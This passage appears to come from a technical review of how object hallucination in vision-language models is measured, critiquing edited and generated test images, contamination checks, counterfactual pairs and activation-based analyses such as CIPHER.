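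For each type, they measured the distance between the embeddings of a photograph and those of its regenerated copy. The distances were smaller in a version of MiniGPT-4 without a Q-former than in one with it, and smaller in a version of LLaVA with several projection layers than in one with a single layer. The versions with smaller distances also had smaller differences in hallucination between photographs and regenerated images. For LLaVA, the gap on AMBER's overall score was 4.35 points with several layers and 6.41 with one.

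This is suggestive, but the versions differ in more than the mapping network. The MiniGPT-4 version with a Q-former uses the language model Vicuna, and the one without a Q-former uses LLaMA-2. The two LLaVA versions have the same mismatch. Either the language model or its training could explain the difference in hallucination.

The mapping network also can't create a difference between two images. It receives only the encoder's features, so it can only enlarge or shrink differences already present in them. Some of these will be legitimate differences in content, since the copy isn't identical to the photograph. A cleaner experiment would keep the encoder and language model fixed, train several mapping networks on the same data, and test them on pairs that show the same objects in the same places.

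### When the generator and the questions both change

ODE reports the largest apparent effect of the choice of generator. On the Long-tail pairs, LLaVA-1.5 answered 51.3% of existence questions correctly with images from FLUX and 94.3% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For CogVLM, the figures were 41.4% and 92.8%. If the generator alone caused these differences, scores on generated images would be a very poor measure of object hallucination.

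But the object pairs probably changed too. Tu and colleagues present the Stable Diffusion test as an example of updating the benchmark, which they say introduces new pairs of objects and new combinations of attributes. They never say they kept the pairs fixed, and they attribute the difference in scores to how well the models understand various concepts, not to the generator.

The published scores confirm that the mix of questions changed. Let $q$ be the share of questions about absent objects. With accuracy $a$, and precision $P$ and recall $R$ for the answer "no",

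$$q=\frac{1-a}{1-R\,(2-1/P)}.$$

For LLaVA-1.5, this is 67% on the FLUX images and 41% on the Stable Diffusion images. Three of the other four models are also at about 40% or 41% on the Stable Diffusion images. InstructBLIP is at 62%, so its scores may contain an error.

The new mix accounts for only part of the improvement. If LLaVA-1.5 had kept its FLUX error rates but faced the Stable Diffusion mix, it would have scored about 66%. The rest came from real drops in both kinds of error:

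| Model | False yes, FLUX (%) | False yes, Stable Diffusion (%) | False no, FLUX (%) | False no, Stable Diffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| CogVLM | 84 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42 | 12 | 16 | 48 |

MiniGPT-4's accuracy stayed at 67% because two large changes offset each other. The drop in false yeses could come from the generator, different pairs, or absent objects that were easier to rule out.

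The generator is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and LLaVA-1.5 scored about five points lower on their images than on photographs, whereas the other test with this generator produced a near-perfect score. The choice of objects and questions therefore probably matters a lot. To measure the generator's effect, researchers would have to give both generators the same prompts, ask the same questions, and have people confirm which objects appear in each picture.

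### Running the editor without changing anything

For edited photographs, a no-op control offers a simple way to estimate the effect of the editing process. The researchers run the photograph through the same editor with an instruction to change nothing. Many diffusion editors compress the whole picture and then rebuild it, so they can leave traces even when they make no requested change. The drop in "yes" answers after a removal then splits into two parts:

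$$\text{artifact effect}=\text{yes-rate(original)}-\text{yes-rate(no-op)}$$

$$\text{content effect}=\text{yes-rate(no-op)}-\text{yes-rate(removed)}$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is there a keyboard in this image?" for 94% of the original photographs, 90% of the no-op versions and 35% of the versions without the keyboard. The artifact effect is 4 points (94 − 90) and the content effect is 55 points (90 − 35). A negative artifact effect would mean that the editing made "yes" answers more common.

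This calculation assumes that the editor's traces have the same effect on the answer whether or not the edit removes an object, which may not be true. To remove a keyboard, the editor has to generate a patch of desk, which a no-op edit doesn't require. The traces may also matter more once the keyboard is gone. A slight bias towards "no" will rarely change the answer when the keyboard is in plain view, but it could easily do so when the model is inferring a keyboard from the monitor.

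Running the no-op edit on photographs that never contained a keyboard and asking the same question can test for this. If the rate of yes answers drops on these photographs but not on photographs with a keyboard, the simple calculation underestimates the artifact effect.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) provides the best available no-op result for a recent model. The study tested whether Qwen3.5-9B could tell if an image supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. For 500 image-statement pairs, the researchers used Qwen-Image-Edit once to remove a small object and once to reproduce the picture unchanged.

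They measured how far each edit shifted the model's probabilities for the three answers, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k|.$$

It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they move entirely to other answers. A shift from 80%, 15% and 5% to 70%, 20% and 10%, for example, gives 0.10. The averages were:

| How the model answered | Shift after no-op | Shift after removal | Difference (95% interval) | Changed answer, no-op (%) | Changed answer, removal (%) |
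|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.061 (0.042 to 0.081) | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| Reasoning first, then answer | 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.060 (0.028 to 0.092) | 8.0 | 13.8 |

The researchers conclude that editing artifacts alone can't explain the effect of removing objects, and their results support this. But the no-op shift is still 36% as large as the removal shift when the model answers first, and 57% as large when it reasons first.

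These percentages don't mean that artifacts cause 36% or 57% of the removal effect. Total variation distance ignores direction, so the no-op and removal edits could push the probabilities in opposite ways, and the shifts don't simply add up. The triangle inequality does give a useful limit, however:

$$\text{TVD(no-op, removed)}\;\ge\;\text{TVD(original, removed)}-\text{TVD(original, no-op)}.$$

When the model answers first, the average shift between the no-op and removal versions must therefore be at least 0.061.

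The no-op shift may be larger with reasoning because a tiny change in the image can alter an early word of the reasoning, which may then change what follows. Visible artifacts may have little to do with it. If the model chooses its words with some randomness, even two runs on the same file could differ. Running the original image twice would show how much of the 0.079 comes from this randomness.

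The removal shift is also smaller than a hallucination test should produce, because the researchers removed whatever small object a model had picked out, and in many cases that object may have had nothing to do with the statement. Asking about the removed object itself should produce a much larger shift, and so a smaller artifact share. The 3.6% of answers that changed after the no-op is probably more useful for judging an existence test, though it comes from one model, one editor and a different task.

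### Repeating the test with another editor

If a result depends on the traces left by one editor, it should change when researchers use a different one. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) tried this in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*. They removed 1,306 objects from 307 scenes, one at a time, and had 19 models and 227 people describe the scenes in one sentence each. They counted an object as important if removing it changed the meaning of the descriptions a lot.

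The team used Nano Banana 2, a Google image editor, for the main experiment. The models agreed with the human reference group on the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes, compared with 73% for a second group of people. The team then redid all 1,306 removals with MAT, the older inpainting network that MERLIM used, and retested all 19 models. Every model still fell significantly short of the human level. Compared with the human participants, the models still gave more weight to large, central and eye-catching objects and less weight to people in the scene.

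MAT works very differently from Nano Banana 2 and leaves more visible artifacts, so this test is good evidence that the main findings don't depend on one editor. However, Wen and colleagues describe retesting the models but not the human participants. If the human descriptions still came from the Nano Banana 2 images, the models and the people were given different edits, which could widen the gap between them. The test also used scene descriptions, so it doesn't measure how much a false-yes rate would change.

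Wen and colleagues also looked for changes outside the erased object. In one picture, removing a television also removed the pink glow its lights cast on the wall. They compared the pixels outside the mask before and after each edit and found that the amount of change correlated only weakly with the object's size (−0.17). The relationship between these changes and the descriptions was about the same for people as for 18 of the 19 models. Unintended changes are therefore unlikely to explain why the models put more weight on large objects.

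But they go too far in claiming that neither the models nor the participants noticed any artifacts. The 14 people who checked the images were asked whether the object was gone, not whether the picture looked edited.

A smaller test that swapped image editors gave similar results. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain their answers, edited something the explanation mentioned, and asked again. For example, if a model said it recognised a tennis racket by its strings, the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface. A language model then judged whether the new answer and explanation fitted the edited image.

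Here are the shares of consistent responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with two editors and two judges:

| Judge | Gemini 3 Pro Image | FLUX.2 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Changing the editor moved the score by 0.01, while changing the judge, which also picked the features to edit, moved it by 0.06 to 0.08. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.05 or 0.06, so the editor could still have a modest effect. Under the Qwen judge, the gap between editors was larger on a more detailed grading scale, with scores of 0.65 for Gemini's editor and 0.60 for FLUX.

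Ding and colleagues also excluded edits that failed an automatic check, which probably made the two editors look more alike. To pass, an edit had to change more than 10% of the pixels in the target area and less than 30% of the pixels elsewhere, so a passing edit could still alter more than a quarter of the background.

Swapping editors is most convincing when the editors have different weaknesses. BEAF and ROHE don't provide this comparison because both used LaMa to remove objects. Repeating a few hundred of those removals with a current diffusion editor and asking the same questions would be an inexpensive way to test whether signs of editing change models' answers.

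### Filling an empty patch and photographing both versions

A no-op edit doesn't make the editor generate a new patch. To test the effect of a generated patch, researchers could mask an empty area of the desk, about the size of the keyboard, and have the editor fill it in. The keyboard would still be in the picture, so the correct answer to every question would stay the same, and any change in the yes-rate would come from traces of the fill or from chance.

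This control works best if the empty area is close to the object and has a similar background. Even then, bare desk is easier to fill than a space where a keyboard left shadows and reflections, so the filled patch may show fewer traces of editing than removing a real object would.

Researchers can avoid that problem by photographing the scene with and without the object, as Winter and colleagues did for ObjectDrop. The researchers also have an editor erase the keyboard from the first photograph. The two versions without a keyboard then show nearly the same scene, but only one has traces of editing. The difference between their yes-rates is the artifact effect in the images that matter most for a removal test.

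Here is what the results might look like for a set of such scenes (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Keyboard present? | Yes-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Yes | 96 |
| No-op edit | Yes | 95 |
| Empty patch filled in | Yes | 94 |
| Keyboard erased by the editor | No | 40 |
| Keyboard taken away by hand | No | 46 |

The no-op calculation would give an artifact effect of 1 point and a content effect of 55. But removing the keyboard by hand lowered the yes-rate by only 50 points, 6 fewer than erasing it digitally. The benchmark's false-yes rate would therefore be 40%, compared with 46% on real photographs. Applying the no-op edit to the photograph without the keyboard would show how much of the 6-point difference came from processing the whole image and how much from the filled patch.

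The method is practical, but the 100 scenes in ObjectDrop's evaluation may be too few to measure an artifact effect. If the model's answers to the two keyboard-free versions differed in 15 of 100 scenes, a 6-point artifact effect would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. With 600 scenes and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would be about 3 points.

Photographing a scene with and without an object works only if somebody can move the object, which rules out most of the street scenes in COCO. A sensible compromise would be to use a few hundred photographed pairs to measure how much a particular editor's artifacts change a particular model's answers, then use that editor to make a much larger benchmark of similar scenes. The measurement would have to be repeated for each new model, since the same artifacts may affect some models' answers and not others'.

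## Whether an edited or generated image is new to the model

An edited COCO photograph is new only in one patch, and the model may have trained on everything around it. A test image can be new in its pixels, in its scene (the particular arrangement of objects, setting and viewpoint) or in its combination of objects, and one kind of novelty doesn't guarantee the others:

| Image | Pixels | Scene | Combination of objects |
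|---|---|---|---|
| COCO desk with the keyboard erased | New only in the patch | Old | Slightly unusual |
| COCO desk with an octopus pasted on | New only where the octopus is | Old | Probably new |
| Generated dog with a frisbee | New | New but typical | Old |
| Generated deer with a keyboard | New | New | Rare |
| Photograph taken after training | New | New but usually typical | Usually old |

The pasted octopus may not even bring new pixels, because some of AutoHallusion's cut-outs come from other COCO photographs.

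### Memory or context?

A model that has memorised the desk photograph could recognise it from the wall and the monitor, and answer yes because the original had a keyboard. A model that was not trained on the photograph could also answer yes, because desks with monitors usually have keyboards. BEAF counts both answers as Stubbornness.

Some image models remember particular photographs. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes a test of this in CLIP. Researchers take a caption from the training data and use the model to find similar public images. From these they guess which objects were in the original photograph, including objects the caption leaves out. They then repeat the test with a reference model that was not trained on that photograph. If the first model leads to better guesses, the difference comes from memory rather than general knowledge of which objects tend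 to appear together. It was still unclear in 2024 how to detect such memory in models like LLaVA.

The same idea would work for edited images. Researchers could train two copies of a model, leaving a set of photographs out of one copy's training data. They could then erase objects from those photographs and ask both copies whether the objects are present. Any additional "yes" answers from the copy trained on the original photographs would measure the effect of remembering them.

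It takes fewer resources to make the same edits to photographs that an existing model has and hasn't trained on. The closest published comparison seems to be in POPEv2, where Li and colleagues covered one object in each of 500 COCO training photographs with a black box. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered yes to 51% of the questions about covered objects, and Qwen2-VL-72B, from 2024, to 36%. They then made a second set from COCO's 2017 validation photographs, which they treat as unseen, and LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 score on that set.

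This fits the memory explanation, but an F1 score also depends on the uncovered originals, so the false-yes rates for the two sets would be better evidence. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder may also have been trained on the validation photographs, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed CLIP's training data.

However, results on BEAF and ROHE make it unlikely that memory of individual photographs explains most of LLaVA-1.5's false yeses. Parts of BEAF's older COCO split may have been in the model's training data, an overlap that ROHE avoids. If memory caused many of these errors, LLaVA-1.5 should say yes both before and after an object is erased more often on BEAF than on ROHE, but its rates on the two benchmarks are within a point of each other. The benchmarks erased different objects, which could hide a small effect.

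A model cannot have seen photographs taken after its training, but these can also differ from its training photographs in other ways. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, examined an existing set of 300 photographs used in training and 300 Flickr photographs collected afterwards. They trained a simple classifier on image features from DINOv2, a separate vision model, and it distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.949. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had no access to the tested model, so it can only have used differences between the photographs themselves.

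A model could therefore do worse on later photographs because they look different or are harder. One way to allow for this is to ask about two objects in each edited picture, one that the edit erased and one that was never there. With invented numbers:

| Yes answers (%) | Training photographs | Later photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, erased from the picture | 60 | 50 |
| Mouse, never in the picture | 45 | 42 |

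On the later photographs, the model answers yes 8 percentage points more often for the keyboard than for the mouse, perhaps because keyboards are more common or because the edit left a trace. On the training photographs, the gap is 15 points. The extra 7 points are an estimate of the effect of memorizing the originals, which contained a keyboard but no mouse.

### Does a better score on COCO show contamination?

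Tu and colleagues claim that leaked images inflate scores on older benchmarks. To support this, they compared three sources of images with similar content: COCO photographs from POPE, recent photographs from the internet, and pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their charts, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023, performed best on the COCO photographs. They scored only slightly lower on the generated images than on the recent photographs.

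They conclude that contamination probably inflated the COCO scores. That is possible, but they acknowledge that the internet and generated images don't have exactly the same content. The recent photographs may also be harder or have less reliable labels. A model that trained on many COCO photographs may also be good at COCO's style and 80 object types without remembering any test images.

Earlier research reported an AUROC of up to 0.82 for methods that try to detect whether a model trained on a given image. But when Miyamoto and colleagues built matched sets of training and non-training images from similar sources and periods, current methods scored only about 0.5. The earlier methods may have succeeded largely by recognising differences in the kind of image, and such differences could also explain the gap in ODE's comparison.

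Repeating ODE's three-way comparison with one object erased from every image could separate the two explanations. If COCO photographs are easier, a model should do better on them than on other images both before and after the object is erased. If the model has memorized them, it should do better on the originals but worse on the edited versions, because the memorized answer is now wrong.

### Generated pictures and familiar data

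Generated images have new pixels, but the generator and the tested models learned from the same kind of data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on images from LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures. Miyamoto and colleagues used a vision encoder trained on LAION's English part, which has about 2.32 billion image-text pairs. A generated dog with a frisbee will probably look a lot like the thousands of dogs with frisbees in such an encoder's training data.

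Even ODE's Fictional pairs, which have no record of occurring together, may not be new to a model. If that record comes from AMBER's 1,004 photographs, it is far too small to show that a pair is absent from the web. A pair that appears in one of every 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,004, but LAION's English part would contain roughly 232,000 examples. To claim that a combination is held out, researchers would need to search the tested model's training data, which is impossible for most commercial models.

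Generators may also fail to produce unusual combinations, for instance by leaving out the keyboard or turning it into something a deer might stand next to. Direct figures on rare pairs are hard to find. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. They regenerated images so that a different answer to a multiple-choice question became correct. After people discarded pictures that didn't clearly support the new answer, 440 of 765 remained from one benchmark and about a third of 1,500 from another. The OpenCHAIR team discarded only 3% of its images, but those only had to match a caption.

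Park and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the generator's trouble with written text and complex shapes, so their figures don't show how often it fails on an unusual pair such as a deer with a keyboard. The figures suggest, however, that discarding failures can make a test easier. On the original images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 37.8% on the questions kept from the second benchmark and 32.9% on the full set, though Qwen2-VL-7B gained less than two points. If generators mostly fail on the strangest pairs, a filter like ODE's will remove those and keep the more familiar ones. Publishing the share of images rejected under each of ODE's four rules would show how serious this problem is.

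### Training on the test

An edited or generated image is no longer new to a model if the model's developer trained on it after it became public, whether deliberately or by collecting web data. Zhou and colleagues reused BEAF images in UniHall, for example, so the training data of a model like GPT-5.2 may include them. A developer can also train on similar pictures and questions, which prepares the model for the test even if the test images are new to it.

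Tu and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on generated images on which it had hallucinated, then tested it on the AMBER benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The share of absent objects that the model correctly denied rose from 71.0% to 96.0%.

AMBER's existence questions are all about absent objects, so a model that had learned only to say no would score 100%. This apparently big improvement could therefore come from a greater tendency to say no.

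The attribute questions are more revealing, because about half of them have "yes" as the correct answer. The last two attribute figures after training follow from the published recall and F1 score:

| Result on AMBER (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Absent objects correctly denied | 71.0 | 96.0 |
| False attributes correctly denied | 50.7 | 90.7 |
| True attributes wrongly denied | 6 | 76 |
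| Accuracy on all attribute questions | 72.5 | 57 |
| Captions with a hallucinated object | 36.1 | 28.5 |

The fine-tuned model denied three-quarters of the attributes that were present. Its F1 score on these questions rose from 64.8 to 68.0, but always answering "no" would give about 66.7. A tendency to answer "no" could therefore explain most of the gain on existence questions.

The captions are better evidence of a real benefit. Fewer of them contained a hallucinated object, and they still mentioned 50.4% of the listed objects, compared with 51.4% before fine-tuning. But ODE takes its objects from AMBER, so only the photographs were new to the fine-tuned model, not the kinds of object. Testing the model on questions about objects that are in the image, including some that AMBER doesn't cover, would show how far the improvement extends.

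### New versions and private tests

Researchers can replace a test before models learn it. ODE can easily draw new pairs and generate new pictures, and UniHall's search can produce any number of altered images and prompts. But scores on different versions of the test may not be comparable.

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on existence questions about Long-tail pairs was 43 points higher on the second version of ODE than on the first. A model tested only on the second version would therefore look far better than an equally good model tested only on the first.

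Running some older models on both versions would help, but it wouldn't give a single correction for every score, because different models' scores changed by different amounts. MiniGPT-4 scored 63.4% on the first version and 66.7% on the second, while LLaVA-1.5 went from 12 points behind MiniGPT-4 to 28 points ahead. (Tu and colleagues' comparison of the two versions lists 67.1% for MiniGPT-4 on the first, but that is its score on Fictional pairs.) It would be better to change only the pictures, keeping the pairs, questions and share of "no" answers fixed, and to have people check the labels each time.

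Automatic checks make frequent updates easier but less reliable. When Park and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model instead of human reviewers to filter their regenerated images, it kept 294, including 41 that the reviewers had rejected.

The alternative is to keep the test private and publish only the scores. This protects the images for longer and keeps scores comparable, but outsiders can't check the labels. RePOPE found wrong labels in POPE only because POPE was public. Testing a commercial model also means sending it the images, so the test stays private only if the company doesn't train on them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and a sample of images, keep the rest private, and release everything once a new version replaces it. An edited COCO photograph would still not be new to the model, because the original is already public.

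### Changing the task instead of the image

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model*, argue that altering the input is a poor way to detect contamination. A model may still recognise a slightly altered question and give the memorised answer, while a larger change may alter the question's meaning or make it ambiguous, so that a lower score is hard to interpret. They propose keeping the image and changing the task. The model answers a question about the image, captions it, writes a new question about it and judges whether a proposed answer is correct. A model that has only memorised answers should do much better at the first task than at the others.

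One experiment simulated a leak of test data by fine-tuning two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model, on the questions and answers of the RealWorldQA test. The 3B version's question-answering accuracy rose from 58.8% to 96.2%, while its captioning score fell from 88.5% to 85.2% and its question-writing score from 70.8% to 63.4%. The 7B version's question-answering accuracy rose from 63.3% to 96.2%, and its captioning score fell by less than a point.

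Liu and Zhang use the spread of a model's scores across the four tasks as a sign of contamination. The standard deviation rose slightly for the 3B version, from 11.1 to 11.8, but fell from 13.3 to 10.3 for the 7B version, the opposite of what they predict. It fell because the leak brought the 7B version's weakest score, on answering questions, closer to the others. A wide spread can also have causes other than contamination. On another test, GPT-4.1 scored 99.1% on captioning and 77.4% on answering questions, the reverse of what leaked answers would produce.

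Their objection to small changes applies to edits that leave the correct answer the same, such as cropping or added noise. In a counterfactual pair the correct answer changes, so a model that recognises the picture and repeats the memorised answer gets it wrong. Park and colleagues built their method on this. In one example, they regenerated a road scene so that the speed limit changed from 35 to 45. They deliberately trained models on the original test questions, then compared accuracy on the original and changed images. These are some of the results, with three passes over the leaked data except in the last row:

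| Model and test | Training | Original images (%) | Changed images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMStar | Clean | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMStar | Leaked | 99.0 | 56.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, NaturalBench | Clean | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, NaturalBench | Leaked | 98.6 | 53.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RealWorldQA | Clean | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RealWorldQA | Leak mixed into normal training | 51.8 | 50.0 |

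The models trained on leaked questions did much worse on the changed images, while the clean models did as well or better. NaturalBench uses pairs of real photographs, so signs of editing can't explain the drop there. Park and colleagues also found that small changes worked better, because a contaminated model could go undetected when the new picture looked too different from the original and it answered from the image instead of from memory.

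The last row is the most realistic case but gives much weaker evidence. The leaked questions were a small part of 665,000 training examples, each of which the model saw once. The 1.8-point drop is eight questions out of 440, which could be chance. The leak also hadn't raised the score on the original images, so there may have been little memorisation to detect.

For these leaks, counterfactual pairs gave a clearer signal than changing the task. But Park and colleagues treat any drop in accuracy on the changed images as a sign of contamination. This rule doesn't work for removal tests, because it is valid only if the changed image is no harder than the original for a clean model. A model that relies on context will do worse after a removal even if it has never seen the original, so the rule would wrongly classify it as contaminated. A contamination test for object hallucination requires comparing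 the drop on photographs the model trained on with the drop on matched photographs it didn't train on.

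## Comparing a model's internal activity on matched images

A false yes doesn't show where in the model the mistake arose. When a model reports a keyboard that somebody has erased from a photo of a desk, its vision encoder may have missed the change, or the encoder may have registered the change and the language model may have answered based on what desks usually hold. To tell these apart, researchers look at activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every image patch and word and passes to the next layer.

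A model's activations on a single picture reflect the monitor, the lighting and the wording of the question as well as the keyboard. In a counterfactual pair, one image has the keyboard edited out and most of the rest stays the same. If the question is also the same, any difference between the two runs must come from the missing keyboard or from something else the edit changed.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead adds enough random noise to the image embeddings to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component of the model at a time. This shows which components carry visual information, and the paper covers recent models such as Qwen3-VL. But the noise destroys the monitor and the desk along with the keyboard, so the results can't show which components carry information about one particular object.

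The type of damage can also change the findings. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) compared noise with pairs of real photographs that differ mainly in one thing, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. In BLIP, a 2022 model, only the last of the feed-forward layers stood out when the paper used noise, but the middle ones also stood out when it used the photograph pairs. Pairs made by inpainting with Stable Diffusion gave patterns much like those from the photographs, which is some evidence that the inpainting itself didn't cause the patterns. However, the questions asked which of two things the picture showed, not whether an object was there.

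### Averaging the differences into a direction

Suppose researchers have $N$ pairs of images, with and without a keyboard. They run the model on both images in each pair with the same question and record the activations at some layer $\ell$. They subtract one set from the other and average the results:

$$d_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\ell,i}^{\text{absent}}-h_{\ell,i}^{\text{present}}\right).$$

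The difference for one pair includes incidental details, such as the wood grain where the keyboard used to be. These details vary from pair to pair, so they mostly cancel out. Whatever all the pairs have in common stays in $d_\ell$, which researchers call a direction.

Researchers can then change the activations along that direction while the model answers a new question. If the direction represents absence, adding a multiple of $d_\ell$ should make "no" more likely, and subtracting it should make "yes" more likely. Researchers can also remove the activations' component along the direction. If none of this affects the answers, the model probably doesn't use the direction, even if it separates the two groups of images perfectly.

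Most published work on matched images concerns an object's colour or size, not whether the object is present. Its main source is Visual CounterFact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. It has 575 colour pairs, such as a red strawberry and the same strawberry in blue, and 877 size pairs, such as a strawberry bigger than a fly and one smaller than a fly.

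In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues computed a direction from 200 of the colour pairs and added it to three models' internal activity as they named the colours in 293 other recoloured images. Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.4% for LLaVA-1.5, from 83.6% to 87.0% for InternVL2 and from 88.4% to 91.8% for Qwen2-VL. The gains are small (four images for LLaVA-1.5), and each model's result is from the best of five layers.

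### Copying activations from one run into the other

The other procedure, activation patching, tests whether a particular part of the model affects the answer:

1. Run the model on the picture with the keyboard, ask "Is there a keyboard?", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the picture without the keyboard and record its answer.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer replace some of the activations with the saved ones. The later layers then continue from there.
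4. Try other layers, positions and components, and see which copies turn "no" into "yes".

A score can also register partial effects. Let $\Delta$ be the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No". The share of the gap that a copy closes is

$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{copied}}-\Delta_{\text{without}}}{\Delta_{\text{with}}-\Delta_{\text{without}}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 with the keyboard, −2 without it and 1 after the copy, then $R=3/6=0.5$.

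The comparison works best on pairs that the model gets right. If the model says yes to both images with equal confidence, the denominator is zero and there is nothing to trace. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses inpainted COCO photographs to exclude objects that a model still detects after their removal. This suits a study of how models locate objects, but it discards the cases in which the model hallucinates the removed object.

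A more useful check for a hallucination is whether the activations differ even though the answers don't. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this for colour in ten models. When a model called a blue banana yellow, its activations differed from those for a yellow banana about as much as when it correctly answered blue. They conclude that the models encode the colour but don't use it in their answers. Traces of recolouring could account for part of the difference, since only the blue banana was edited. But classifiers trained to predict the colour from the activations also did about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not, which supports the conclusion.

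Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then copied activations from each model's run on the yellow banana into its run on the blue banana, using 100 colour pairs for each of nine models. Copying every position at one layer changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. A complete copy would do the same at any layer, because the later layers would repeat the calculation for the yellow banana and reach its answer. The result therefore does not prove their claim that the chosen layer affects the decision.

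Copying only the image positions changed at least 70% as many answers as a full copy, and nearly 100% in most models, while copying only the text positions changed at most 2%. So partway through these models, the information that decided the colour was still in the image positions.

Copying internal activity at only the last position, where the model produces its answer, changed 0% to 1% of answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that this common technique fails in vision-language models, but whether it fails probably depends on the layer. The model computes its answer from the last position of the final layer, so copying the activity there has to change the answer.

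In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) got large effects from the last position, in the second half of the network. They used the same recoloured image and changed the question from "What color is this strawberry here?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?". Between 2.5% and 4.8% of attention heads, the components that move information between positions, mattered most. Switching them off changed 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour to the visible one, but changed at most 7.5% of answers about the visible colour. The models included Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025.

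A similar group of heads might cause a model to report a keyboard on a desk without one, because desks often have keyboards. If so, switching those heads off should reduce false "yes" answers. Lietzow and colleagues tested only colour, so this remains a guess.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an experiment on the presence of objects, although it used image models that count shapes, not vision-language models. One picture had a rectangle and two squares, and its partner had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activations at certain middle layers from the first picture into the second raised the count from one to two. The rectangle was in both pictures, so its activations must have carried information about the squares. Similarly, the patches that show a monitor may carry information about the keyboard, so copying only the keyboard's patches could miss part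 of the effect.

### CIPHER: removing what the edited images have in common

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) presents CIPHER, which applies the averaging idea to object hallucination. CIPHER starts with 5,000 photographs and their captions from COCO's training set. GPT-3.5 adds plausible but absent objects, such as a bunch of grapes, to each caption. Guided by the altered caption, Stable Diffusion 1.5 then redraws the photograph from a partly noised version, keeping the general layout but adding the new objects. Each photograph gets five edited versions, for a total of 25,000 edited images.

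The vision-language model then processes the original photograph with its true caption, and each edited version with that same caption. At each layer, Dastmalchi and colleagues average the activations over the words of the caption and over the five versions. Subtracting the original's activations gives one difference per photograph. They stack the 5,000 differences into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ that account for most of them. Together these directions form a subspace. As the model writes a new caption, CIPHER removes the part of each activation that lies in the subspace:

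$$h^{\text{clean}}=h-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\langle h,v_j\rangle v_j.$$

It does this in layers 16 to 32, with $r$ set to 8 for LLaVA-1.5, 32 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 64 for MiniGPT-4. The model needs no retraining, and captioning takes no longer.

The test used 500 unedited photographs from COCO's validation set. These are the percentages of captions with at least one hallucinated object:

| Model (all 2023) | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Nullu | CIPHER |
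|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 13.6 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial captions and picks the best. Dastmalchi and colleagues measure CIPHER's improvement over greedy decoding, but CIPHER uses beam search, so the second column is the fairer baseline. They also chose the number of directions and the layers based on scores from this kind of test, which may slightly inflate the results.

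The captions didn't improve just by mentioning fewer objects. In a related test with longer captions, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 64.1% of the listed objects that were present in the images before the change and 64.6% after it. The rates for the other two models also changed little.

Nullu, an earlier method, finds its directions by altering only the captions. It achieves between two-thirds and three-quarters of CIPHER's improvement over beam search, so most of the benefit is available without edited images.

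### When the direction means "edited"

CIPHER compares images that have all gone through Stable Diffusion with untouched photographs. The learned directions may therefore represent traces of Stable Diffusion's redrawing as well as anything to do with hallucination. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the traces are always on the same side of the comparison and never cancel out. The decomposition may even pick up these traces more strongly than the added objects, because the objects vary from picture to picture while all 25,000 edited images share the redrawing.

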